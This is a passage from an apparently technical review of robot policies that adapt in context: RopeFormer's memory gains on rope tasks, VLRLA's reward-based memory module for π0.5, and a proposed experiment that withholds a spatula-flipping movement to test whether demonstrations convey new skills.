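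4. The simulator clears the memory and creates another rope.

After training, the weights stay fixed. The policy never receives the rope's properties or calculates an estimate of them.

To measure the effect of memory, Wu and colleagues ran the same trained network on 384 simulated ropes, with five attempts per rope. In one condition it kept its memory between attempts, and in the other it started each attempt afresh. The table gives the average time to reach the required rotation across the second to fifth attempts, counting failures as 10 seconds.

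| Task | Visible points on the rope | Memory cleared | Memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing | 1 | 7.39 s | 4.89 s |
| Swing | 6 | 5.64 s | 4.34 s |
| Twirl | 1 | 5.79 s | 4.95 s |
| Twirl | 6 | 4.16 s | 3.89 s |

With one visible point, memory also raised success at swinging from 48.2% to 79.8%. With six points, success rose only from 74.7% to 77.7%, perhaps because the rope's shape already reveals some of its properties. But when twirling the stiffest third of the ropes with one visible point, the policy was 0.21 seconds slower with memory than without. In whipping, memory reduced the tip's largest deviation from the line by only 0.07 to 0.53 centimetres, depending on the angle.

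Wu and colleagues then ran the policies on a Unitree H1-2 humanoid, using physical ropes that were new to the policies. Over three attempts, the average time to reach the target rotation fell from 8.57 to 5.92 seconds for swinging and from 3.23 to 2.13 seconds for twirling. In the whipping task, the robot hit an average of 0.2 of three table-tennis balls on its first attempt and 2.3 on its third. The real-robot tests had no cleared-memory condition. However, each series of three attempts began with an empty memory, and the team ran three series with every rope in the swinging and twirling tasks, so gradual changes in the equipment are unlikely to explain the improvement.

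RopeFormer's adaptation could be a kind of recognition. The simulator covered wide ranges of rope properties, and the policy may be working out where a new rope falls within them. Testing ropes well outside those ranges would show whether it can adapt beyond them. The policies also learned each type of movement in simulation, so they use the history to adjust a known skill rather than to learn a new one.

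### VLRLA: learning from rewards

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, added a memory module to π0.5. The module receives the robot's earlier observations and actions, together with a reward that shows whether each attempt succeeded. It then computes a correction Δz to z, the internal description of the scene and instruction that π0.5 uses to choose its actions:

z′ = z + Δz

Only the module changes during training, and nothing changes afterwards. It is trained on histories in which the robot gradually improves. In simulation, Shi and colleagues saved attempts made while reinforcement learning was improving π0.5. On the real robot, they started with unaided attempts, then had a person correct a third of each attempt, then two thirds, and finally all of it. To predict the later actions in such a history, the module has to learn how behaviour changes with experience.

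| Simulated tasks | π0.5 | π0.5 after reinforcement learning | VLRLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six training tasks | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.2% |
| Six held-out tasks | 53.3% | 60.8% | 60.6% |

VLRLA's gain was smaller on the held-out tasks, and not all of those were very new. One was to put an object to the right of another, and training had included putting one to the left. The table also doesn't show how much of the gain came from memory, because VLRLA was trained on data that the original π0.5 never had.

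A separate experiment with a simpler version of VLRLA tested memory more directly. Without its history, the policy stayed near 0% success on two tasks. When it repeatedly received the history of its first attempt, it improved once and then stopped, so continued improvement depended on new experience. The near-zero score is weaker evidence about memory, because a missing history may be as unfamiliar to this policy as an empty prompt is to a prompted policy.

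On a real robot placing fruit in containers, VLRLA succeeded in 19 of 45 first attempts and 28 of 45 fourth attempts, compared with 21 of 45 for π0.5. It also did better than π0.5 with a red pepper and a metal pot, neither of which was in its training data. But a pepper differs from an apple in shape, weight, friction and stiffness. Shi and colleagues didn't vary these separately, so VLRLA may have found a better place to grip without learning anything about the pepper's weight or surface.

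In another test, the robot had to put a power adapter on one of two plates without being told which was correct. Success rose over 44 runs once the robot had received a reward for its first choice. It had trained on placing the adapter on each plate, so the reward selected between two known skills, as a demonstration often does.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Whether a demonstration can convey a new movement is testable if researchers control the training data. Turning over a flat object with a spatula would be a suitable movement to withhold. The experiment could work as follows:

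1. Search an open dataset for anything turning over, using the recorded movements as well as the labels, and remove every example whatever the object. The search has to include any human videos used in pretraining.
2. Keep recordings of the robot carrying the spatula and pushing a foam disc with it. Both objects are then familiar, and the robot has experience of their weight and friction.
3. Train one policy on the full dataset, a second without turning over, and a third that also lacks any tilting of a held object, such as pouring. Replace the removed recordings with others so that all three policies train on the same amount of data.
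4. Move the disc and test each policy with a correct demonstration, none, and a conflicting one of the spatula pushing the disc.

With a correct demonstration, the three possible effects predict different results:

| What the demonstration does | Full training data | No turning over | No turning over or tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only selects a known skill | Turns the disc over | Pushes or carries the disc | Pushes or carries the disc |
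| Also combines known movements | Turns the disc over | Turns the disc over | Fails to turn it |
| Also conveys a new movement | Turns the disc over | Turns the disc over | Turns the disc over |

The policy trained on the full data shows whether the robot can physically do the task. Another baseline should simply replay the recorded movement, aligned with the disc.

The experiment would need to withhold several movements, because a result for the spatula might not hold for twisting or throwing. Patel and colleagues' open code and generated tasks would make a simulated version practical. Skild AI could run a larger one, since it has already trained comparison policies on subsets of its data, but a 1,000-hour subset would probably be too small. At that size, its demonstration-prompted policy often failed even on tasks it had trained on, so a failure to learn a withheld movement would be weak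 evidence about S1.
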